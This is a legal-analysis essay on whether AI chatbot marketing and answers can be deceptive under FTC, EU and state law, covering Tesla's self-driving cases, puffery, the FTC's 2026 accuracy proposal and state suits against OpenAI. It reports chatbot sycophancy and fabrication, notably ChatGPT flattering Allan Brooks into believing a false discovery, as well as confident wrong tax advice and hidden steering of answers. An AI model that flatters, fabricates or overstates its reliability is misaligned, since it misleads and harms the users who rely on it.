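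Both statements are specific enough to check. Musk conceded on a 2024 earnings call that Tesla would have to upgrade the older computers of customers who had bought Full Self-Driving. A warning to stay attentive does little to qualify the hardware claim, because a car can need supervision today and still contain all the hardware it will need to drive itself later. Tesla's more relevant qualification was that the feature had to await validation and regulatory approval. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025) records that the plaintiff produced evidence that Tesla had never applied for the California approval a self-driving car would need.

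In that order Judge Rita Lin allowed thousands of California buyers to sue together. The hardware claim appeared on the page describing the software from October 2016 to August 2024. Tesla doesn't run television or magazine advertisements and sells directly to the public, so Lin inferred that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the software would have read that page. She excluded buyers of a cheaper package, Enhanced Autopilot, because its main features did not require full self-driving and the claim was therefore immaterial to their decision, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drivers Can Pursue Class Action Over Self-Driving Claims, Judge Rules* (2025).

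The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the class certification on 16 October 2026. The plaintiffs could not show that every buyer had seen the hardware claim, and the case raised too many individual questions about what each person had read, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case is still pending. The drivers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to review the ruling, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

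This ruling would make a class action over a chatbot slogan difficult, since many people start using a chatbot without visiting its marketing page. A claim conveyed by the chatbot's answers would avoid part of the problem, because every user sees answers. But users see different answers, and a company would argue that each conversation left a different impression. Regulators have an easier case, since the FTC does not have to identify anyone who was actually misled.

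Tesla's warnings did help it against investors. Two Michigan pension funds had sued over its statements about the safety of its autonomous driving technology, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected their claims in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), two weeks before the DMV's decision. The judges noted that Tesla had said the technology needed a "fully attentive driver," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025). They therefore read Musk as saying that a driver is safer with the technology than without it, not that the car drives more safely than a person.

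The two outcomes can be reconciled. Musk's safety statements did not specify what was being compared, and the warning clarified this. In the DMV's case, the warning had to reverse the ordinary meaning of "Full Self-Driving." The audiences and legal standards also differed, so the investor ruling offers only modest support for AI companies that rely on disclaimers.

### The Munich case

A German court had reached a similar result five years before California. The Wettbewerbszentrale, an industry-backed association that sues over unfair advertising, challenged Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and of a phrase that translates as "full potential for autonomous driving." In July 2020 the Munich Regional Court ruled that the wording misled consumers because it suggested that the car could drive without human intervention. The court reached this conclusion even though Tesla's site also told drivers that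 they had to supervise the system actively.

Tesla appealed and kept selling the option in Germany under the same name for several years. The 2020 ruling is therefore better evidence of how one court reasoned than of what German law now forbids. In October 2026 Tesla dropped its "Self-Driving" branding to appease European regulators, according to a headline in Claims Journal.

### Where puffery ends

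To decide whether a boast is puffery, American courts usually ask whether it is too vague to have a factual meaning, whether anyone could measure or test it, and whether a reasonable buyer would rely on it. "Full Self-Driving" is hard to defend as puffery on all three questions, since anyone can check whether a car drives itself and a buyer would care whether it does.

*Pizza Hut v. Papa John's*, which the federal appeals court in New Orleans decided in 2000, is the best-known case on how a boast can turn into a factual claim. Pizza Hut sued under the Lanham Act over Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court considered the slogan by itself puffery, because nobody can prove that one pizza is better than another.

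In 1997, however, Papa John's began running advertisements that contrasted its sauce, made from fresh tomatoes, with Pizza Hut's, made from tomato paste, and compared how the two companies made their dough. These descriptions were broadly true, but they implied that the differences made Papa John's pizza better, and Papa John's had no good evidence that they did. The court held that the slogan, which had been harmless in the earlier campaign, became a misleading statement of fact when it appeared alongside those comparisons.

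Papa John's still won, because the court required Pizza Hut to show that the misleading message was material and Pizza Hut had not done so. The FTC would have found materiality easier to establish, since it presumes that claims about a product's central characteristics are material. The outcome is therefore less reassuring for an AI company facing a regulator than for one facing a competitor.

European law has a version of the same defense. Article 5(3) of the UCPD preserves the common and legitimate practice of making "exaggerated statements or statements which are not meant to be taken literally." This sentence ends a rule that protects especially vulnerable groups, such as children. A trader who exploits such a group's credulity is judged by how its average member would react, but an obvious exaggeration doesn't become unlawful merely because a few credulous people believe it.

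The directive does not mention measurability, although a court would probably consider it when deciding whether the average consumer takes a phrase literally. Its allowance for exaggeration does not protect a false statement of fact. The Munich court evidently did not regard "Autopilot" as an exaggeration that everyone discounts.

### Slogans for chatbots

Chatbot companies mostly avoid names as definite as Full Self-Driving. In its 2026 proposal on AI accuracy, the FTC quoted several slogans from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as evidence of what consumers expect. Sayyed replied that much of this language is aspirational and cannot be proved false, and that treating taglines as binding promises inverts the puffery doctrine.

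"Meet your thinking partner" appears on Anthropic's product page for its chatbot, Claude, and xAI describes Grok as a "Truth-seeking AI companion." "Like an expert in your pocket" therefore most likely comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI went further than that slogan when it launched its GPT-5 model in August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using the model to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject.

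| Marketing | Best argument for puffery | Best argument for a factual claim | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Meet your thinking partner" | Nobody can test whether software is a partner | A partner works in the user's interest, which suggests claim (d), that the product aims at the best answer | Puffery |
| "Truth-seeking AI companion" | Seeking the truth does not promise finding it | It describes the product's aim, which training documents could contradict | Puffery about accuracy, arguably a claim about design |
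| "Like an expert in your pocket" | It is a figure of speech that names no field or level of skill | Buyers consult experts because experts are usually right, which is claim (b) | Depends on the surrounding page |
| Comparison with PhD-level experts | A PhD is not a unit of accuracy, and Altman was giving an impression | It names a level of skill that researchers can test | Probably a factual claim |

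"Truth-seeking" is the hardest of these to classify. *ICLE Comments to the FTC on AI Suppression*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, a policy research group, argues that the phrase resembles puffery unless a more specific assurance accompanies it. That seems right if the phrase is read as a claim about how often Grok makes mistakes. But if xAI had deliberately trained Grok to favor some answers over more accurate ones, the phrase would misdescribe what the company built, and a court could establish that from internal documents without having to define truth. Sayyed would still want evidence that consumers understand the slogan as a statement about training.

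The meaning of the expert slogan depends heavily on context. It mostly suggests convenience on a page with pictures of people planning holidays and writing speeches, but on a page that shows someone asking about a tax deduction, it starts to resemble DoNotPay's "robot lawyer," which the FTC treated as a claim that needed testing. The employee with the spare room might reasonably take "expert" to mean someone who knows the difference between an employee and a self-employed person.

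OpenAI itself supplied this kind of context when it launched GPT-5 by publishing the model's scores on a test of PhD-level science questions. Those scores give "PhD-level" a measurable meaning, much as the tomatoes did for "better ingredients." They would also be OpenAI's best defense, since the comparison may well be accurate for science exam questions. They are a weaker defense of the claim's reference to every subject, because a company would need separate evidence that its chatbot handles everyday tax questions as well as a specialist does, just as Workado needed to test its detector on marketing copy.

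The puffery defence is even weaker when a company advertises a feature that does not yet exist. In May 2026 Apple agreed to a proposed $250 million settlement with iPhone buyers who alleged that it had promoted AI features before they were available, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026).

### When the product makes the claim

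A company can defend every slogan in the table as puffery and still have a product that misleads people by how it behaves. The puffery defense covers exaggerated praise, which consumers are expected to discount, but it doesn't cover demonstrations. In 1959 Colgate-Palmolive ran a commercial for its Rapid Shave cream in which a razor appeared to shave sandpaper, but the surface was actually plexiglass with sand on it. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's view that the undisclosed substitute was deceptive, because viewers believed they were seeing proof.

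Tesla's marketing also relied on video demonstrations. From around October 2016 its website showed a Tesla driving itself, and the company later posted other videos on YouTube. Lin thought it reasonable to infer that such videos reinforced the core message that full self-driving was coming, even where they did not repeat the hardware claim.

A chatbot answer is even further from puffery than a video. The rate and the cap in the reply about the spare room are precise, anyone can check them against the tax code, and people ask such questions because they intend to rely on the answer. All three American tests therefore weigh against calling the reply puffery. The European allowance for exaggerations not meant literally doesn't fit either, since nobody would read a deduction rate that way.

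This is a limited victory for regulators, because a company that loses the puffery defense can still argue that it made no claim. When there is a slogan, the dispute is over whether its words state a fact. With claims (b) and (c), that the product is usually right and would say if it did not know, the regulator must first prove that users infer the claim. The FTC lost *Leonard Porter*, the case about Alaskan crafts, on this point.

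The companies' best reply is that answering a question is not advertising. The International Center for Law & Economics accepts that the FTC can police false marketing, but it regards a chatbot's answers as an expressive product, comparable to search results, which one federal court has treated as opinions. On this view, an agency that punished inaccurate answers would have to judge the truth of a vast number of statements about every subject.

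Older case law on books gives the reply some support. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable to readers who became severely ill after relying on it to pick mushrooms. Reference books have always used a confident tone, and few people would call that a deceptive practice. But the same court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot can resemble an encyclopedia or a chart, depending on what someone asks it.

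The reply works best against claim (a), that a particular answer is true, because the statement about the spare room concerns tax law and only indirectly the chatbot. The reply is weaker against claims (b) and (c), which concern the product itself. Neither Section 5 nor the UCPD is limited to advertising, and Volkswagen's oil-filter instructions were not an advertisement.

There is also a commercial reason to doubt the distinction. The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok offer free versions and sell subscriptions. Someone deciding whether to pay has usually seen dozens of free answers, which serve as samples and probably influence the decision more than any slogan. If those answers give a false impression of how reliable the paid product is, it hardly matters to the buyer that each was also a reply to a question.

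## The FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

In its five cases about AI performance, the FTC relied on what each company had said about its own product. In July 2026 it proposed to find one implied claim in the marketing of the whole AI industry. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would treat a company as deceptive if it secretly steers its AI system's answers toward aims that users do not expect. The commissioners voted 2-0 to publish the proposal on 1 July, and the public had until the end of the month to comment. It is unclear whether the FTC had adopted, changed or dropped it by early December. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC interprets the law, and the agency would still have to prove deception case by case.

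### Where the proposal came from

President Trump ordered the FTC to write the statement in Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. He gave the agency 90 days to explain when the FTC Act's ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted by the International Center for Law & Economics). The FTC took more than twice that long. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, had urged it in March 2026 to take public comments first.

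The state law the FTC had in mind was Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which targeted algorithmic discrimination, meaning automated decisions that disadvantage people because of traits such as race or sex. The FTC said in its announcement that the act "appears to coerce companies" into altering their models' output to serve the state's ideological objectives. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that Colorado had already repealed the regulations at the center of the dispute. In its own summary, reposted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC calls the act "recently revised."

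This history explains why the FTC wrote mostly about ideology when it could have written about wrong tax advice. Its examples include a developer that trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts and a company that sacrifices accuracy for "equity" to avoid liability under Colorado's law.

### The argument, and which claim it uses

The FTC first argues that AI companies have told customers, both outright and by implication, that their systems "aim to produce the best output possible" within the limits of technology and resources. Besides the slogans discussed earlier, it cites Anthropic's comparison of Claude to a brilliant friend and OpenAI's remark that it is working hard to make AI more useful and reliable.

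The FTC argues that users trust these systems with questions about health, money and relationships, and have no reason to suspect that a developer has built in a hidden agenda. It cites a statistic that people accept AI answers without further fact-checking more than 90 percent of the time. In its view, if a company trains its model to pursue an undisclosed aim at the expense of what users asked for, the users' belief is false and the company has deceived them. The company's motive is irrelevant, and complying with a state law is no excuse. A company can avoid liability by clearly disclosing that its system puts other objectives first, and the disclosure must be more prominent the further the system departs from what users expect.

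The implied claim is (d), that the company built the product to aim for the best answer. The FTC does not assert claim (a), that a given answer is true, or claim (b), that the product is usually right. It acknowledges that AI companies claim only to strive for accuracy. In a footnote, it distinguishes deliberate steering from hallucinations, which it attributes to technological limitations.

The proposal would therefore not help the employee with the spare room if the chatbot had simply confused the rules for employees with those for the self-employed. But if its developers disapproved of tax deductions for home offices and had secretly trained it to talk people out of claiming them, the company could be liable even if the chatbot answered every other tax question correctly.

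Another federal proposal, a draft of purchasing rules from June 2026, comes closer to claim (c), that the product would say if it did not know. It would require language models sold to the government to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, cite the draft as an example of government-compelled statements, which they think could not support a deception case. The rules would protect the government as a customer, and the FTC did not base its proposal for consumers on the expectation that a product will acknowledge uncertainty.

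The FTC also concludes that Section 5 preempts, or overrides, any state law that requires an AI company to deceive its customers. Critics from several camps rejected this. The FTC Act contains no clause overriding state law, so the agency would have to show a conflict, such as a company being unable to obey both laws. Sayyed pointed out that a company could obey both by altering its model as Colorado requires and telling users it had done so. The International Center for Law & Economics knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to obey both. According to EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), only Congress can preempt these laws, and its attempts to do so have failed. Sayyed would have the FTC keep only the modest point that obeying a state law is no defense to deceiving people.

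### The case for the proposal

Chatbot users cannot easily detect a hidden objective. A user who gets a wrong deduction can eventually find the right rule, but one who gets a subtly slanted answer may never have reason to check it. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to early 2021, called this a genuine consumer protection concern. He agreed that AI is not exempt from Section 5, that motive doesn't matter, and that a disclaimer buried in terms of service is inadequate. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' comment, *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), also treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue, since people use them for financial, legal and medical decisions.

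Some industry-friendly commenters also accepted parts of the plan. The International Center for Law & Economics supported a national framework instead of a patchwork of state rules. ACT, a trade group for app developers, asked the FTC to say in its final statement that it would judge consumers' expectations by the product and its use. People expect different things from a tax assistant than from a chatbot that plays a fictional character.

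The FTC also has a good precedent in its treatment of search engines. It has long told them to label paid results, because otherwise people will assume that the engine chose those results on their merits, even if it never says so. This assumption is a version of claim (d). Even Szóka and colleagues, who oppose the proposal, concede that a chatbot may deceive users if it recommends products because of a hidden financial interest.

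The proposal extends this reasoning from hidden payments to hidden ideology. If deception depends on what the user believes, the reason for the steering seems irrelevant. Szóka and colleagues argue that it matters under the First Amendment, because an economic motive helps make speech commercial and therefore subject to FTC authority.

### Whether consumers infer the claim

Sayyed mainly objects that the FTC assumed the claim without the extrinsic evidence that its 1983 policy requires when an implied claim is not clear from the advertising. The proposal contains no survey of what people think AI companies train their models to do. Sayyed also notes that the FTC concedes that AI systems pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this, so the FTC has to explain which undisclosed objectives would surprise them.

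The 90 percent figure does little to fill this gap. It comes from a Forbes article about Anthropic's research, which found that 8.7 percent of users checked important facts and claims in their conversations with Claude. Szóka and colleagues point out that the others may have been busy, lazy or not very interested in the answer. The figure would also miss anyone who checked outside those conversations, such as on a government website. If people skip checking because they trust the product, the most likely reason is that they think it is usually right, which is claim (b), the one the FTC chose not to use.

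The marketing also varies too much to support a single claim about the whole industry. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), contrast xAI's promise of "unfiltered answers" with Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure." A buyer could reasonably expect Claude to decline some requests that Grok would accept. The groups also note that the FTC reminds companies to substantiate their claims but offers no comparable evidence for its own.

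These objections are persuasive against the broad claim that a chatbot puts the best answer ahead of safety, politeness and cost. The FTC would need a survey to show that users believe it. A narrower claim, that the company has not secretly trained the product to mislead the user, is far more obvious and would be much easier to establish. Few people would pay for a chatbot they believed had been trained to mislead them, and under *Kraft* the Commission might be able to rely on its own reading of a company's marketing. Sayyed suggested that the FTC could also use its power to demand information from companies to learn whether the steering it fears takes place at all. The proposal's main evidence of such steering is one news account of an Anthropic employee's remarks.

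EPIC disagrees with the FTC about what consumers expect. It argues that people assume companies obey the law, including state laws against discrimination, so a company that adjusts its model to comply with Colorado's act is meeting their expectations. EPIC cites a poll in which 75 percent of respondents wanted companies to have to prove that AI used for decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. But the poll shows support for a rule, not what people believe about how existing products work, so EPIC needs a survey of consumer expectations as much as the FTC does.

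The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the FTC's assumption that correcting for bias makes a system less accurate. A tenant-screening program that wrongly rates reliable tenants from one group as risky would become more accurate if its developer fixed that error. But a developer could also change a program's scores in ways that made its predictions worse. The effect depends on the particular change, so a regulator would have to test the system before and after the change.

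A related technical criticism is that a language model has no natural state for a company to alter. The law firm ZwillGen calls the opposite belief a misconception. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF explain that a model is poor at most useful tasks after its initial training on text, and that developers must then teach it how to answer questions, partly by collecting people's preferences among sample answers. The FTC therefore could not order a company to restore a "truthful" original. The criticism is less damaging to claim (d), because a regulator can compare two finished versions of the same model. If the company's own tests showed that one version gave better tax answers and it released the other to serve an undisclosed aim, the regulator would not need to know what an unaltered model would have said.

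### What the companies' warnings answer

The International Center for Law & Economics argues that AI companies already warn users about the limits of their products. OpenAI has stated that "accuracy will never reach 100%." Anthropic's consumer terms warn that answers may contain material inaccuracies even when they appear accurate, and tell users to confirm the answers independently. Google warns people not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice. Given these warnings, the center sees little basis for thinking that a reasonable consumer expects perfect accuracy or complete neutrality.

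This is a good answer to claim (a) and at least a partial one to claim (b). But the FTC's proposal depends on claim (d), which the warnings barely address. Buyers who read that a kitchen scale may be off by a few grams do not learn from this that the manufacturer set it to read high. Likewise, a user who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes can still believe that its maker was trying to avoid them.

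### When a company trains a model to guess

The exemption for hallucinations is based on the assumption that they result from the limits of the technology, but one of the FTC's own sources gives another cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 post from which the agency took OpenAI's remark about useful and reliable AI, argues that common training and testing methods reward a model for guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a developer knows this and keeps the incentive, some of the resulting errors come from a design choice.

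Suppose a chatbot is asked 100 tax questions. It answers 70 correctly and guesses on the other 30, getting six of them right, for a total of 76 right answers and 24 wrong ones. A version that answered "I don't know" to those 30 instead of guessing would have 70 right answers and no wrong ones. The guessing version scores higher on any test that counts only right answers, but someone about to file a tax return would probably prefer the version that doesn't guess.

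According to ZwillGen, the FTC objects to a company "intentionally" producing "a worse output in service of another objective." A company that had both versions ready and released the one that guesses to raise benchmark scores or lengthen user sessions could fit that description, because it would have sacrificed reliability for an aim that users did not know about. The FTC says that motive is irrelevant and mentions profit as an example, so the company could not defend itself by showing that its aim was commercial rather than ideological.

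The company would reply that 76 right answers are better than 70, and that "best output" never meant "fewest errors." It might add that users dislike chatbots that often decline to answer. To refute this, the FTC would have to show that users expect a chatbot to say when it doesn't know, which is claim (c), and the proposal contains no evidence of that either. The exemption is also more convincing when the cautious version would have refused many questions it could have answered correctly, or when nobody had found a practical way to build one.

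The exemption should therefore depend on what the company knew and what it could have done, which its internal tests may reveal. Sayyed wants a broader exemption, with the FTC stating that "ordinary multi-objective optimization" does not violate Section 5. A company that trained its model to guess could then argue that it was covered because it was balancing error rates against helpfulness.

### Are chatbot answers protected speech?

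Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that Section 5 covers a company's claims about its product but not the content of an expressive product. They approve of the cases against DoNotPay and Workado, which concerned claims about what a product could do. Hardly anyone would regard it as ordinary consumer protection if, in their example, an agency announced that newspapers imply they aim at the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological goal must change its editing or carry a prominent disclaimer.

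The FTC's history offers some support. Szóka and colleagues note that the agency has sued encyclopedia publishers over their sales practices, although publishers also advertised accuracy and impartiality. In 2004 the agency's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to act on a petition that called Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" deceptive, explaining that the agency could not evaluate it without evaluating the news itself.

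The First Amendment gives commercial speech less protection than other speech. In its basic form, commercial speech proposes a sale. The reply about the spare room doesn't propose a sale, so a court would probably not treat it as commercial. A chatbot's recommendation of a particular brand of tax software might be commercial, especially if the software company had paid for it.

It is less certain whether chatbot answers count as the company's speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to include and how to arrange them as expression, and said that the government may not "un-bias" private speech. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that AI companies make similar editorial choices when they select training material and set policies for answers. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the ruling but wrote separately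 that the analysis may differ when a company leaves editorial choices to a language model, because it is unclear whether a person with speech rights has made them.

In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The lawsuit was against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The ruling did not remove users' own First Amendment right to receive information, which does not depend on whether software or its maker has a right to speak.

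If the First Amendment protects the answers, their falsity alone does not remove that protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a man had lied at a public meeting about receiving the Congressional Medal of Honor. The Supreme Court struck down the law that made this a crime, and its lead opinion rejected a general exception for false statements. But the First Amendment does not protect fraud, and the government can also restrict misleading commercial speech. A company that misrepresents its product's reliability to sell subscriptions has a much weaker free-speech defense than the man in *Alvarez*.

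The FTC would therefore run the greatest constitutional risk if it punished a company merely because claim (a) was false. A company that makes claim (b), (c) or (d) to win customers is engaged in commercial speech. The case is harder when the regulator has no advertisement and infers the claim from the answers alone. A court might see those answers as samples of a paid product, or it might decide that the regulator is really policing their content.

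A 2020 ruling about a diabetes book shows how a court can separate a claim about a product from the product's content. The FTC had sued the book's publisher, Agora Financial, in federal court in Maryland. The court declined to make Agora produce scientific proof for the book's medical theories, but it found two advertising claims actionable. Agora had advertised that the book's program had nothing to do with changing one's diet, although part of it dealt exclusively with diet. The court had to look inside the book to judge that claim. Agora had also called the program scientifically proven, without any evidence of testing.

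Szóka and colleagues cite the case to show how narrow the FTC's power is, and argue that the agency "cannot police claims of accuracy" without policing accuracy itself. That problem is serious when the subject is a disputed episode in history, but much smaller when a company advertises reliable tax help and its chatbot misstates who can claim a deduction, because the tax code gives the answer. Sayyed similarly advised the FTC to limit its theory to objectively verifiable matters.

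The focus on ideology makes the FTC's position harder to defend. Sayyed observed that the FTC's examples of wrongful steering all run in one political direction, while it exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content the First Amendment does not protect. But undisclosed safety rules also steer users away from what they wanted. Courts are especially hostile to government action that favors one viewpoint, so a policy on how often chatbots get settled facts wrong might survive more easily than this one. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF would still object, because no agency can apply an accuracy standard without examining what a system said. Whether the government could compel the disclosures the FTC wants is a separate constitutional question.

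### Unfairness as an alternative

The FTC took no position on whether hidden steering is also unfair. An unfairness case would avoid the argument over what consumers believed, but the agency would have to show substantial injury. Sayyed doubted that an answer someone finds politically disagreeable would count as substantial injury, since FTC policy generally excludes emotional harm. A wrong answer that leaves the employee with a tax bill is more likely to count.

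The International Center for Law & Economics thinks the First Amendment would block even that case. On its reading of *Alvarez*, a regulator cannot treat false information as an injury in itself and must tie the case to an unprotected category such as fraud. But fraud requires a misrepresentation, so the regulator would again have to prove a claim. The regulator could answer that the injury is the tax bill, not the sentence that led to it. The Ninth Circuit's refusal to hold a publisher liable for its mushroom encyclopedia suggests that courts may not accept this distinction when the harm comes from following published information.

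The center also argues that dissatisfied users can switch to another chatbot. Switching helps people who notice that an answer is wrong, but the employee would not have noticed until the tax authorities did. Sayyed was more careful, writing that alternatives are not enough when a practice is undisclosed and hard to detect.

In 2023, the FTC used its unfairness authority against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, alleging that it had used face recognition in its stores without properly testing its accuracy and that false matches had harmed customers. EPIC relies on this case to argue that discriminatory algorithms are unfair. Chatbot errors differ because users choose to ask and can usually verify the reply, even if few do, whereas Rite Aid's shoppers had not asked the system anything and could not check its output before employees acted on it. The comparison is closer when a business makes customers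 go through a chatbot for something they need, such as a refund or an insurance claim, and then acts on the chatbot's mistakes.

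## The state lawsuits against OpenAI and the defence that users were warned

On 1 June 2026, a month before the FTC published its proposal, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The FTC's proposal exempts hallucinations, but Florida treats ordinary errors as part of the deception. Florida courts must give "great weight" to federal interpretations of Section 5 when they apply the state act, so the federal rules on implied claims and fine print matter there too. Eight more states filed their own suits on 14 October. By early December, no court had ruled on the merits of any of the nine cases.

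The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has 309 numbered paragraphs and ten counts. Most of it concerns teenagers, suicide, violence and Altman's management of OpenAI. Its only fraud count is entirely about whether ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. Only six paragraphs appear under the heading "ChatGPT is Not Reliable or Trustworthy." But those six, and the twelve before them on OpenAI's marketing, are probably the most direct attempt yet by an American regulator to use claim (b), that the product is usually right, against a general-purpose chatbot.

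### What Florida says about accuracy

Florida relies on a mixture of advertisements, remarks and design features. They support different claims, and OpenAI has a different reply to each.

| Statement or feature | What users might infer | OpenAI's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business | (b), for practical work | They show what the product can do and state no success rate |
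| Altman's phrase "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | (b), in many subjects | Puffery, or a fair summary of test scores |
| A blog post saying that ChatGPT agent beats people at data science tasks by a significant margin | (b), for that kind of task | It is a test result and it is true |
| Social media posts about using ChatGPT to manage one's healthcare | (b), and perhaps (c), that it would say if it did not know | The posts don't offer a replacement for a doctor |
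| Frequent agreement and flattery | (d), that it aims at the best answer | An unintended fault, since corrected |
| First-person pronouns and emotional language | That the product has human qualities | Users know that it is software |

Florida objects that the advertisements never mention that ChatGPT can be wrong or invent information. In its press release, the Florida Attorney General's office went further and accused OpenAI of having "actively downplayed" dangerous errors. For everyday errors, the complaint offers little evidence of this beyond the omission in the advertisements. Omitting a risk is not always deceptive, and car advertisements don't mention breakdowns because buyers already know that cars break down. Florida would do better to argue that buyers don't know how often ChatGPT fails at the tasks the advertisements show, such as diagnosing a sick crop.

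Florida has not yet produced that evidence. Its main statistic comes from a study by public broadcasters, which found problems in about 45 percent of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. That figure covers several companies' products and includes poor sourcing. The study found major accuracy problems in 20 percent of answers. Florida also lists lawyers whom courts fined between $1,000 and $10,000 after ChatGPT invented cases for them. These incidents prove that hallucinations happen, but not how often. Evidence about news questions and legal research is also little help to a court in judging answers about farming, which is the same weakness that Workado's accuracy figure had.

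Florida could avoid much of this difficulty by arguing that OpenAI lacked substantiation for its claims, which would require the company to produce its own evidence of reliability. Its deception count instead alleges that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as able to carry out complex tasks, despite knowing that it "often" gives inaccurate information. A product can carry out complex tasks and still often be inaccurate, so to show deception Florida has to prove that the advertisements also implied a level of reliability.

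Florida's allegation about tax advice is the most useful one for the employee with the spare room. Citing a March 2026 CNBC article, the state alleges that ChatGPT gave wrong tax advice and confidently added, "You do NOT need a CPA" (certified public accountant). That sentence is also a statement about the product, because it invites the user to rely on ChatGPT instead of a professional, which is close to an express version of claim (b). It also contradicts OpenAI's general advice to check important information, just when the user is deciding whether to check.

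Florida cites a study in which members of the public who used AI did no better at identifying medical conditions than people without it. Two users in the study described similar symptoms of a brain hemorrhage. One was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. But the study measured how well people did with a chatbot's help. A person can leave out a symptom or misread a correct reply, so the result is not the chatbot's error rate. It is still relevant to advertising that promotes ChatGPT to ordinary people for identifying medical conditions.

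### Agreement as a claim

Florida and the eight other states all argue that ChatGPT's manner is deceptive. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a repost of *Platformer*'s account, reports the eight states' allegation that OpenAI engineered the chatbot to be agreeable and engaging to build trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) also lists simulated compassion among the features that allegedly led people to trust the product and spend more time with it.

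A person's agreement is informative only if they would disagree when you were wrong. If a chatbot agrees with nearly everything, its agreement is almost no evidence that the user is right, but the user may still take it as the result of an assessment. This resembles claim (d), since users who think they are getting an assessment assume that the company built the product to make one. Florida cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no." That ratio is suggestive but not conclusive, because people may ask many questions to which the right answer is yes.

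The case of Allan Brooks is better evidence. Brooks, who had not finished high school, was musing about mathematics when ChatGPT began praising his ideas as a major discovery. It later told him that he had broken modern cryptography. When he asked whether this was real or role-play, it said it was not role-playing and he had found "something real." Weeks later he learned that ChatGPT had made it all up. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him in 91 percent.

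Brooks had in effect tested claim (c) by asking ChatGPT whether he could believe it. Florida also alleges that ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory, and that he bought one immediately. If so, the false impression led directly to a purchase, which would satisfy even the narrow European idea of a transactional decision. This one extreme conversation shows how an answer can work as advertising, though it cannot show what most users infer.

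Florida calls the excessive agreement a deliberate feature. OpenAI says an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model gave too much weight to short-term user feedback, and it withdrew the update within days. It conceded that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous." Under the Florida act, a practice can be deceptive without intent to deceive. Intent matters more for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, which require that a company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The concession would help Florida show that OpenAI knew by the end of April 2025.

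The allegation about pronouns is weaker. Florida argues that ChatGPT falsely presents itself as human by using "I" and emotional language, and notes that in one experiment people judged an OpenAI model to be human more often than they did actual humans. But participants in that experiment had to guess which partner was the machine, whereas people who open ChatGPT already know they are talking to one. In its complaint, Florida anticipates this objection by suggesting that users may believe the machine is conscious, but it does not explain how that belief would make someone trust wrong advice about a tax deduction.

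### The October suits and OpenAI's answer

Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separately in their own courts. West Virginia filed in a Mason County court, according to the News and Sentinel's *West Virginia joins seven states suing OpenAI over alleged risks to children* (2026). All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans. OpenAI had been under pressure for some time before the suits. Iowa had joined a bipartisan letter asking OpenAI and other companies for more quality control over chatbots, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). By June 2026 a coalition of states was investigating OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

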